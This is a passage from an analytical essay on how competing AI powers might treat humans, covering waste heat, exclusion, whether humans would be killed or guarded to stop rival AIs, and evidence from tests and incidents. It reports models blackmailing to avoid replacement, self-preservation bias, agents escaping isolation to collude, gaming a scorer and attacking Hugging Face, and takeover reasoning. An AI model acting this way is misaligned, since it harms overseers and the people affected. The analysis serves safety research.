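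If food prices rose sevenfold and incomes stayed the same, a family that had spent 15% of its income on food could not afford the same food. Families without land or shares in AI companies would go hungry first.

Pollution can hurt owners too. A company has to pay for a field it wants, but it can poison a river without paying anyone unless a law requires payment. Wide ownership of land and shares would therefore protect people better against high prices than against pollution. Human factory owners have some selfish reason to limit pollution because they and their families breathe the same air as everyone else. AI powers would want to avoid dust, corrosion and overheating, but they would have no selfish reason to avoid a gas that damages lungs but not metal.

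Today's data centres give a sense of scale, although humans decide where to build them and how much power they get. Their electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, while the world's total rose by 3%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion that year, and the agency expected their investment to grow by a further 75% in 2026.

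The IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and 17% growth brings that to about 485 in 2025. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. If their use kept growing by 17% a year, it would double about every four and a half years and match all the energy that humanity uses now in about 37 years.

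Local effects can be much larger. Data centres used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023. The authorities restricted new connections to the grid around Dublin, which they could do because humans run the grid.

### Species that lost their land and species that people hunted

Humans have harmed other species both by taking their land and by killing them. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reports on the state of nature, found that changes in land use had done the most damage on land and in fresh water since 1970, ahead of direct exploitation such as hunting and logging. In the sea, the main cause of damage was direct exploitation, mostly fishing.

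A likely reason for the difference is that people want the fish themselves, but in forests they mostly want the land and have no use for the animals. AI powers that no longer needed human labour would similarly want the land and energy that humans use, so the ranking for land animals is the better comparison. It suggests that humans should worry at least as much about exclusion as about attack.

The comparison is weak in several ways. The ranking measures damage to nature in general, and a species can lose most of its habitat without dying out. Species that die out often lived in one small area, while humans live on every continent. Humans can also move, store food, change what they eat, and see what is happening and object to it.

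Hunting is also a poor analogy for conquest. Hunters kill animals for meat, skins or sport, whereas the more likely reason for AI powers to attack humans would be that humans threatened them. Wolves are a closer parallel, since people deliberately wiped them out in many regions to protect livestock. Few species have been that much trouble to humans. The record therefore provides little evidence of how a stronger party treats a dangerous weaker one, and humans might be dangerous to AI powers for a long time.

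### How much heat the Earth can take

Even industry that emitted no carbon dioxide or poison would release heat. About two-thirds of the world's energy supply escapes as heat before doing anything useful, and the rest turns into heat afterwards. A computer, for example, turns almost all its electricity into heat.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules. That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or 0.037 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate a figure of 0.04 watts per square metre from 2022 data. They study how long a planet can stay habitable if a technological civilisation on it keeps using more energy.

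If energy use doubles six times, it becomes 64 times as large and releases about 2.5 watts of waste heat per square metre. That heat alone would be of the same order as the present warming effect of human greenhouse gases, for which Balbi and Lingam cite 2.7 watts per square metre and more recent estimates give about 3.6. The recent estimate for all human influences together is lower, at about 3.1, mainly because particles in the air reflect some sunlight.

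Balbi and Lingam calculate the resulting warming, ΔT, with a simple formula:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1].

Here Q is the waste heat per square metre. S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. T₀ is the Earth's average temperature without the extra heat, 288 kelvin or about 15°C. Starting from 0.04 watts per square metre in 2025, the formula gives these results:

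| Doublings | Waste heat (W/m²) | Warming | Date with yearly doubling | Date with five-yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.8°C | 2031 | 2055 |
| 9 | 20 | 6°C | 2034 | 2070 |
| 10 | 41 | 12°C | 2035 | 2075 |
| 12 | 164 | 40°C | 2037 | 2085 |

Six doublings would add seriously to the warming that greenhouse gases already cause, but people could survive it. The next few doublings would be far more dangerous. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6°C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12°C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42°C, the planet could start to lose its water.

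The formula probably underestimates warming. For today's total human effect of 3.1 watts per square metre, it gives about 0.9°C, but the Earth in 2025 was already about 1.4°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. The formula leaves out changes that warming causes, such as melting ice and more water vapour in the air. But it also assumes the Earth has had time to warm fully. The oceans absorb most of any extra heat, so if energy use doubled every year, the temperature would lag behind.

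The dates are less certain than the physics because they assume that rapid doubling began in 2025, which it did not. Energy demand grew by 1.3% that year, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), and the Energy Institute found that supply grew by 1.7%. At 1.7% a year, six doublings would take nearly 250 years. If yearly doubling started in 2040, all six would be complete in 2046.

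Energy use can also grow more slowly than the economy. Over the past 75 years, the world economy grew 14-fold while energy demand grew sixfold. If that relationship continued, the economy would double about nine times in the time energy use doubled six times.

It is uncertain whether industry could ever double every year. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that automated industry would have a reason to build smaller and smaller machines, since small objects take less time to make. Bacteria copy themselves faster than larger organisms do, but only when they are surrounded by food, and factories have to wait for mines, power lines and deliveries. The essay also predicts that growth will eventually run into physical limits.

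If AI powers became efficient enough to halve the heat released per unit of output, they would delay each date in the table by only one doubling time, or one year if industry doubled yearly.

Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power or fossil fuels because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly dark, perfectly efficient panels would add 30% as much heat for the same amount of energy. Switching to such panels would allow less than two extra doublings of energy use for the same heat, and real panels would allow even less growth because they turn much of the light directly into heat.

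Solar panels also take up land. After six doublings, the world would use about 1,280 terawatts. If panels turned a fifth of the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere into power, they would have to cover about 19 million square kilometres, roughly an eighth of the Earth's land and more than all the world's cropland. Clouds would increase the area needed. AI powers could put many of the panels in deserts or at sea instead of starting with farmland, but using solar power to avoid some of the heat would still take up a great deal of space.

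### How little it might take to spare humans

AI powers would foresee this damage and could change their plans. Whether they did would depend on how much they cared about humans and what protecting them would require. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt discusses this for AI systems that have seized effectively all power, but his argument about industry would also apply to AI powers that gained it peacefully.

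He thinks that if AI systems had no reason to keep humans alive, their industrial expansion would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans or using living things for energy and materials. But keeping humans alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If AI systems expanded for ten billion years, a month would be about one part in 120 billion of that time. Like Christiano, he concludes that an extremely small motive to spare humans could be enough, either slight care for them or payment from someone else who cared.

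Such a small motive might not save much else. Greenblatt points out that AI systems could destroy the natural world while keeping people alive in a shelter. They might also scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, which he thinks might take only a trillionth of all resources. Preserving the Earth would take more, though probably less than a billionth. People in a shelter would survive but lose nearly all their resources and influence.

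Soares's point that an AI could use the energy in living things also applies to the natural world, but the gain would be small. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates from memory that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about as much energy as the land receives from sunlight in ten days. Christiano called this a rounding error compared with the effect of the delay.

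Greenblatt thinks AI systems would probably (perhaps 85%) have a small motive to keep humans alive, with about a 20% chance that the motive would not be enough. He later became more pessimistic about how many people industrial expansion would kill, in the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. All these numbers are guesses, and he calls his notes "pretty low-effort".

He describes several ways a small motive could fail, including impatience. If an AI power valued resources 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce their value by almost 1%, millions of times more than a billionth. He adds that impatient AI systems would be less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with humans.

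An AI power might also neglect to spare humans. Human organisations rarely take on small tasks unrelated to their main work, even when the tasks would take few resources and their members would be mildly in favour. Greenblatt thinks this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely in AI systems that are reorganising a whole planet.

The remaining danger he describes is a massive industrial race in which AI systems cannot coordinate. In a balance of power, this danger matters more than the others.

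### What a month's delay means in a race

Christiano also guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay expansion by "more like a month than a year". As in the asteroid example, the delay would matter mainly to an AI power that accepted it while its rivals did not. How far it fell behind would depend on how fast it and its rivals were growing.

Suppose two equal AI powers each double in size every year, and one of them stops growing for a month. When it starts again, it is 2^(−1/12), or about 94%, of its rival's size. It would be about 99% if they doubled every five years, half if they doubled every month, and about a twentieth if they doubled every week.

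A 6% gap would rarely upset a balance of power. Suppose an attacker needs to be one and a half times as large as a defender to win. A power could then safely pause for a month to spare humans as long as the doubling time was longer than about seven weeks. If growth were faster, pausing could get it conquered, and even a power that cared a good deal about humans might decide not to pause.

A lasting slowdown would be worse than a single pause. If the careful power had to keep its factories away from people and limit its pollution, it might need 13 months for each doubling while its rival needed 12. After ten years, the careful power would be about 41% smaller than its rival. Christiano's figure of one month is a guess about the total delay, and he notes that it depends heavily on the pace of AI development.

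Rivalry could also lead AI powers to take things from humans that they would otherwise leave alone. Christiano thinks that AI systems at war with one another might seize human resources to win. Suppose two AI powers each have a strength of 50, and human power stations would add 10 to whichever took them. Both might prefer humans to keep the stations, but neither wants to face a rival with a strength of 60. Each then has a reason to seize the stations first, in a conquest aimed at the rival rather than the humans.

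AI powers that preferred slow growth might not be able to prevent any of this. Greenblatt points out that rapid expansion will happen even if only some of them want it, unless the powers coordinate or the others fight to stop it.

### Whether AI powers would agree on limits

Even AI powers that cared nothing for humans would want some limit on heat, because a hotter Earth makes machines harder to cool. But their limit could be much too high for people. If their machines could work on an Earth up to 40°C warmer, they would have no selfish reason to stop increasing energy use until it had doubled 12 times, though nine doublings could be enough to make biodiversity collapse.

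AI powers could preserve the balance among themselves by agreeing to grow at equal rates, but the agreement would protect humans only if it set a low rate or included a cap.

A cap on energy use should be fairly easy to check. A site that uses a terawatt has to get rid of a terawatt of heat, and satellites can detect that heat with infrared cameras. An AI power could hide some of it, perhaps by releasing it deep in the ocean. If ten AI powers agreed to use no more than 100 terawatts each, together they would release up to about 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If one of them secretly used 105 terawatts, it would add only about 0.01 watts per square metre. Cheating on this scale would do little harm to humans or to the balance of power.

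A cheater would gain much more if growth was fast. Suppose the other AI powers need three months to notice a violation and respond. A cheater that doubles in size every year would be about 19% larger by then, but one that doubles every month would be eight times as large and might be too strong to punish. AI powers would therefore find it much easier to agree on a cap while growth was still slow, or if they also limited the speed of growth.

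Pollution would be harder to control because inspectors would have to test air and water for many substances and trace each one to its source. AI powers would do this for anything that damaged machines, but they would have no selfish reason to test for substances that harmed only living things. Humans would have to do that testing themselves and persuade somebody to act on the results.

### Whether space would relieve the pressure

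Balbi and Lingam mention expansion into space as one way for a growing civilisation to avoid overheating its planet. The industry itself would have to move, because power collected in space and sent to Earth would still end up as heat here. AI powers could then grow far beyond what Earth's climate could bear, and they would have much less reason to fight over farmland.

At first, though, a move into space could make things worse. The first rockets, mines and factories would have to be on the Earth, and each AI power might rush to build them before its rivals claimed the best sites elsewhere. If energy use doubled every year, it would rise from 2.5 to 20 watts per square metre in three years. AI powers that took three years longer to move their industry off the Earth could do most of the damage in that time, even if they all planned to leave.

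## Humans as makers of new rival AI systems

AI powers that moved their industry into space would have little use for human land, but they might still not want to ignore the people living on it. People built the first AI powers and could build another if nobody stopped them.

Soares makes this argument in a few lines of *But why would the AI kill us?*, as an extra reason for an AI with no concern for humans to kill them. It has three premises:

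1. People who have built one superintelligence can build another.
2. The new one could threaten the existing one, even if humans alone never could.
3. Getting rid of people is easier than guarding against whatever they might build.

The argument holds even if AI powers want nothing that humans own. If leaving humans free creates a 1% chance that a rival takes everything, an AI power loses as much on average as if it gave up 1% of its resources. That is ten million times Christiano's estimate of what sparing humans would take, which is perhaps a billionth of an AI's resources. So a very slight concern for humans might not protect them if the premises are true.

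### Whether humans could still build one

Humans currently own the chips, the power stations and the companies that train AI systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for how governments should handle advanced AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to enriched uranium because both are hard to make and the amount someone has largely determines what they can do with it. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. They add that few companies can make the best chips and that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres. If they are right, humans would need the chip factories to build a serious rival AI system, and even with them could hardly build one in secret.

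Exclusion might therefore remove this threat without anyone trying to. If AI powers outbid people for chips and electricity, and universities stop training engineers because nobody hires them, humans lose the ability to build a rival. The threat would be greatest early on, while humans still ran the factories. But AI powers would also depend most on human workers then, so killing the people who could build a rival would harm the AI powers themselves.

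However, the hardware needed might shrink. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't inherently require a data centre. If someone came close to that efficiency, a rival could start on a few old chips in a garage. AI powers would probably find such methods first, but they would still have to guard against humans stealing or rediscovering them.

### Whether a newcomer could catch up

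Suppose an established AI power doubles in size every year, and a newcomer starts at a thousandth of its size but doubles every six months. The newcomer needs about ten years to catch up, and the established power has that long to notice. If both double at the same rate, the newcomer never catches up.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the first mover's advantage in AI might last for years or indefinitely. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a project that started one year late would be behind by a decade of progress at today's pace.

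A newcomer could still matter if the incumbents reached physical limits and stopped improving, because it could then match their quality, though not their numbers. It might also do serious damage while much smaller, for instance with a new kind of cyberattack. In a balance of power, it would not have to match anyone, because a small party can decide which coalition has a majority. This makes Soares's second premise more plausible for a group of evenly matched AI powers than for a single AI that already dominates the world, although he seems to have had the single AI in mind.

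### Killing or guarding

In a footnote, Soares asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He says that taking humans apart sounds much easier than building a monitoring system good enough to stop them while they try to subvert it.

Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI risk, wrote in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that several superintelligent AI police per human would not need many resources compared with what humans need to stay alive. The police would just be more copies of the AI systems and robots already used elsewhere in the AI society.

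A rough calculation supports him if AI powers are technologically mature. A human body uses about 100 watts. If a guard ran on 20 watts, as a human brain does, five guards would use as much energy as the person they watched. Guarding 8.2 billion people this way would take about 0.8 terawatts, or roughly 4% of the energy humanity uses now. The guards would use a few parts in a million billion of the Sun's output.

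The reply is much weaker for the first AI powers. A high-end AI chip today draws about 700 watts. If each guard needed 1,000 watts, five guards per person would take about 41 terawatts, more than twice the world's present energy supply. Early AI powers would have to watch chip factories, data centres and a few hundred thousand engineers instead of everyone. That might well be enough while building a rival took a lot of hardware.

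Christiano makes a similar distinction between advanced and weak AI systems. He guesses that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. But he thinks weak AI systems might find it hard to be sure that humans pose no threat without killing them.

One disadvantage of guarding is that it never ends. If the guards had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of missing a successful project, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 years would be nearly 10%. But the guards would presumably improve over that time, while the humans would have fewer and fewer resources.

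Killing humans would also be risky. It might start a war that rivals could exploit, and survivors of a failed attempt would have a strong reason to build a rival. It also goes further than the argument requires, because neither a subsistence farmer nor a city without chips can build a superintelligence. Soares's premises therefore make a fairly good case for taking away the industry that could produce a rival, but a much weaker one for killing everybody.

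### Who gains from a newcomer

Several AI powers may not agree that a newcomer is a threat. Under the earlier coalition rule, a majority of the total strength can throw out the rest. If three AI powers, A, B and C, have strengths of 50, 30 and 20, then B and C together exactly match A, and no power can safely throw out another. But if A grew even slightly faster than the others, it would have a majority on its own.

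Humans now build D, which ends up with a strength of 12. It takes 10 of this from A and 1 each from B and C:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 30 | 20 | – |
| After D arrives | 40 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| After B, C and D throw out A | 0 | 48 | 32 | 20 |
| If A pays the others to keep D out | 47 | 32 | 21 | – |

B, C and D together have 60 of the 100 units. None of them has more than half of that, so they can safely combine against A and divide its resources in proportion to their strength. B and C each lose one unit when D appears, but they escape the danger from A and might gain a great deal. B and C would therefore like humans to build D, and A would do almost anything to prevent it.

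A can make a better offer than the humans. If it gives B two units and C one unit to help keep D out, no single power has a majority and all three stay in place. In this example, B and C do better by accepting if a war against A would destroy more than about a third of all resources. They don't need to trust A's promises much, because the resources they receive make them stronger.

B and C would also have doubts about D from the start. The example assumes that D takes mostly from the leader, but a real newcomer might take from C, the easiest target, and nobody could be sure beforehand which it would do. It might also disobey its makers. C could get a more reliable ally by copying itself, so it would need humans only if they had chips that C lacked, or if inspectors watched C's sites but not theirs.

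Colonial history suggests that rivalry between powers protects outsiders for a while. In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant noted that the colonial powers constantly fought each other and still subdued the people they found. But in eastern North America, Britain and France both sought Indigenous allies, and nations that could choose between the two had bargaining power. Those nations lost much of that power after France gave up its claims there in 1763.

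Policing humans would be another public good. Each AI power that feared a newcomer would want it done but would prefer that the others do it. A has the most to lose and might do most of the policing itself. B and C might then object to having A's forces stationed around the world's remaining chip factories. A joint inspectorate would meet that objection, though humans would probably have no seat on it.

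### From licences to killing

AI powers that did want to stop humans from building rivals could choose among measures of very different severity:

| Restriction | What humans lose | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for training new models | The freedom to build without permission | Coerced settlement |
| Control of chips | Most advanced computing | Coerced settlement if humans hand chips over, conquest if AI powers seize them |
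| Surveillance | Privacy and secret research | Coerced settlement if humans admit inspectors under threat, conquest if AI powers impose it by force |
| Confinement | Travel and most territory | Usually conquest |
| Killing | Everything | Conquest |

If AI powers already owned the chip factories and simply didn't sell to humans, the control of chips would be exclusion.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the mild measures could work, although they have human governments in mind. A seller of advanced chips would apply for a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Cameras that reveal tampering would confirm that the chips were still in place. A chip could also estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres from how long signals took to reach it, and disable itself if someone had smuggled it across a border.

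An AI power that wanted only safety would have no reason to use more than the mildest measure that worked. If building a rival AI system required a huge data centre, licences and chip controls should be enough. If people could start building one in a garage, AI powers would have to monitor them, and if people kept evading the monitoring, AI powers would become more inclined to confine them. Humans would therefore benefit from making it easy to prove that they were not building rival systems.

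The ability to build rival AI systems also gives humans leverage. They could offer to give it up in return for land and a secure income, and AI powers might accept. But this bargain has the usual commitment problem, because once the factories for building rivals were gone, humans would have no way to hold the AI powers to it.

### What nuclear weapons suggest

States with nuclear weapons have also wanted to keep others from getting them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, most countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament, though those powers still have their weapons more than fifty years later.

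The history of nuclear weapons is fairly encouraging about whether established powers will kill to prevent new rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither happened. The established powers relied mostly on export controls, inspections and diplomatic pressure, and occasionally on sabotage, such as the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

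The incumbent nuclear states didn't keep everyone out. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and some newcomers had help from an incumbent. In the 1950s the Soviet Union gave China extensive nuclear assistance, then withdrew it as relations worsened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. This is close to the case in which C helps humans build D and then has second thoughts.

The comparison with nuclear states has serious limits. Those states trade with the countries they restrain, and many of their citizens would be horrified by a massacre, but AI powers might have no such ties to humans. A new AI system might also improve itself quickly, which a small nuclear arsenal can't do, so incumbents would have more to fear from a single failure of control.

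*Superintelligence Strategy* also describes a form of deterrence among states, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert damage to training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, and they want states to make these steps of escalation clear to one another so that a small attack does not cause a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

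Rival AI powers could treat a human project the same way, which would give them many options short of killing anyone. But the proposal relies on states being able to do the same damage to each other. Humans might be unable to retaliate, so the AI powers would have less reason to stop at the first steps. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend deterrence for major states but want to deny chips altogether to terrorists and other unpredictable groups. AI powers could easily put humans in the second category.

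### Tests of whether models resist replacement

The nearest available evidence about how AI systems might respond to newcomers comes from tests of whether current models object to a successor. In the best-known test, *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 16 models the role of an email assistant at a fictional firm. Each model learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and would replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals.

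In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Some models also misbehaved when the replacement shared their goals and was merely better. No model misbehaved when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals.

Anthropic built the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way for the model to protect its goals. The emails implied that honest persuasion had failed and that nobody else could step in. The company said models tended to choose ethical options when they had them, and that it knew of no such blackmail in real use.

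According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in this test. The company traced the blackmail mostly to what models learn from text before safety training, and safety training at the time included almost no practice in acting with tools. But according to the company's report on Haiku 4.5, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and the company did not trust the results to represent real extreme situations. *Teaching Claude why* concedes that the company's audits still can't rule out Claude taking catastrophic actions on its own initiative.

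In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models performance scores for an old system and a slightly better new one. They asked each model twice whether to switch, using the same scores but telling it once that it was the old system and once that it was the new one. They counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when told it was the old one, but switching when told it was the new one.

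Thirteen of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. GPT-5.2-Chat did it in 61% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. Claude's low rate might reflect excessive deference, since it also accepted replacement by models with worse scores. A high rate doesn't prove a wish to survive, because a model may be arguing for the role it has, as a lawyer argues for a client.

Whether the models accepted replacement depended on the successor. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. One Qwen model resisted less when the prompt described the successor as a modified version of itself, and slightly more when the prompt mentioned a competitor. An AI power with similar preferences might accept its own successors and oppose any system that humans built separately. But Migliarini and colleagues cannot say whether models prefer their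 own product line because of facts they learned in training or because their developers wanted them to.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) used multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations to test how models would set up a more capable successor. Five ordinary open models handed the successor over to the human operator 96% of the time. Hao and Ho then trained versions of these models, each only once, on short statements about what "I" refers to, with no preferences or goals in the training text. Versions that learned to identify with their model family, their goal or their preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of cases. Versions that identified with their exact parameters or with a single running process still chose the operator about 85% of the time.

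Even training a model to value its own survival does not necessarily make it dangerous. In an example from *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a model trained this way worked as a university help-desk assistant and argued against being replaced, but it neither refused nor deceived anyone. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) takes a sceptical view of such talk, attributing it to training on human writing full of people pleading for their lives. That may explain the words, but it would do little to reduce the danger if a model with real power acted on them.

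None of these models is anything like an AI power. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, Anthropic says it does not believe the model has dangerous coherent goals.

The tests also address a different question from Soares's, because a model that resists its own replacement is not trying to stop humans from building other systems elsewhere. An AI power could step aside for a successor that shared its goals and still suppress every project to build a system that did not. A closer test would give several models their own resources, tell them that a human team was building an unrelated rival, and let them choose to ignore, trade with, inspect or sabotage it. It would also have to give the weakest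 model a chance to help the humans.

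## How present AI systems treat one another and the people who use them

No present AI system is an independent party to a balance of power, because companies own the computers that AI systems run on and can switch them off. But researchers can already partly test three assumptions about behaviour that forecasts about AI powers rely on: that AI systems deal more readily with one another than with humans, that they coordinate without being told to, and that people willingly hand decisions over to them. Tests of whether models resist replacement provide little evidence about these assumptions, because they mostly examine one model at a time.

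### A shared taste for AI-written text

AI buyers that preferred AI sellers to equally good human ones could exclude humans from trade without anyone threatening them. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a related preference. They collected human-written texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) write their own versions. Each model then read one human text and one AI text about the same item and chose which item to recommend. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whatever comes first.

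The AI texts might simply have been better. To test this, 13 human research assistants also chose between texts by people and texts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, without knowing which was which.

| Item | AI text by | Models chose the AI text | Humans chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
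| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues count only the gap between models and humans as bias. The gap is 53 percentage points for GPT-4's product descriptions and disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures are rough because only six people judged each kind of item.

Suppose every shopper used an assistant that chose GPT-4's description 89% of the time. A seller who wrote her own advert would make about 12 sales for every 100 made by a rival with the same product and an advert by GPT-4. She could fix this by having GPT-4 write hers too. Laurito and colleagues call the price of such help a "gate tax", which would fall hardest on people who can't afford good models. They also describe a more speculative future, much closer to the exclusion of humans, in which only AI agents and the companies that own the best models can use those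 models, and these agents and companies gradually come to trade mostly with one another.

The computer scientist Zekai Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, doubts that the models were responding to AI authorship as such. Yu suggests that the models may like a certain style, or that the AI texts may have been more polished. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answer that experts probably wrote most of the product descriptions and abstracts, and that human judges liked the AI texts less than the models did. They add that a model which treats a familiar style as evidence of a better product harms human sellers just as a model biased toward AI authorship would. Their reply is weakest for the films, because the models wrote those summaries from only a title and a year, so the human and AI summaries could have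 differed in content as well as style.

Today's models are much better than older ones at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models on various documents. On prose, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. The models in the 2025 study were of GPT-4o's generation or older, so they were probably responding to style. A current model could recognise AI authors and favour them for that reason, or it could correct for its own bias.

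In a world of many AI powers, it also matters whether a model prefers all AI text or only its own. If each preferred only its own, a rival's text would have no advantage over a human's. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from the 2025 study. Models favoured their own texts by only 1.9 percentage points more than their general tastes would predict, which could easily be chance. But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but the data are public.

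This analysis reused old data, so it doesn't show whether newer models behave the same way. Some of the other studies that Żatuchin reviews found that models favoured close relatives from the same developer by 3 to 12 points. Another found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared about four-fifths of the rules that described which web pages they preferred. The evidence so far is consistent with models from different developers having mostly the same preferences, perhaps with some extra favour for relatives.

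A shared preference for AI-written text is the worse result for humans, because rival AI systems might favor one another's offers over human ones. But the experiment shows only how models choose between equivalent offers. The two texts in each pair described the same item, so a model gave up nothing by choosing the AI version, and the result doesn't show that models would accept a worse deal to avoid a human.

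*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models said they trusted human experts more than algorithms when asked directly. But when they saw how well each had performed and had to choose one, they generally chose the algorithm, even though it had done worse. This suggests that asking models about their attitudes to humans is a poor way to predict what they will do.

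Competition could reduce such a bias. An AI power that regularly bought worse goods because it preferred their adverts would fall behind one that didn't. Laurito and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's argument that biased employers eventually stop having any effect under perfect competition, though later models of less perfect markets allow bias to last.

A better test would measure the preference in money. Researchers could give AI agents a budget to buy identical goods from human and AI sellers, after rewriting every advert in the same style and falsely labelling some sellers. Humans would be at a serious disadvantage if agents bought from them only at a 20% discount, but the bias would matter little if 1% was enough. The buyers and sellers should include models from several developers.

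### Agents that found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, describes how the agents organised themselves.

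Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them began to look for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a software system they all used, and one started a message board there to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. One wrote in its private reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

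Agents with impossible tasks shared the aim of making the automated scorer pass them anyway. A trick that worked on every task would help them all, so they divided up the search for one. An agent that arrived about ten hours after the board began became a key coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents taken by METR, nine had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator. Agents passed work on to others and used agreed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would be useful to the group.

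By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents then using the board were taking part in the attack, despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, so they seem to have attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find information there.

This is strong evidence that large numbers of AI agents can organise without anyone telling them to. It is mainly relevant to conquest, because the agents broke into an outsider's systems to get something they wanted, though they weren't trying to gain territory or control over people. Activity on the board fell sharply after many of their runs ended, so the group still depended on computers that humans controlled.

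The incident is much better evidence of how a single AI power might form than of how rivals in a balance of power would treat each other, because the agents ran on several models but all the models were OpenAI's. Copies of one model can cooperate easily because they have similar goals and reason in similar ways. Systems built by competing companies may not be alike in either way.

The agents also had little to fight over, since one agent's pass took nothing away from another. A trick that fooled the scorer was a public good among them, and they worked hard to provide it. But every agent with an impossible task stood to benefit from such a trick, unlike an AI power that has to give up resources to help humans. Some of the agents that took risks for the group believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had less to lose.

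The agents may have worked together because training rewarded passing tests so heavily that they pursued a pass by any available means, and cooperation happened to help. They may also have imitated human teams, which appear throughout their training text. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of misbehaviour. If one training run caused it, other developers' agents might behave quite differently.

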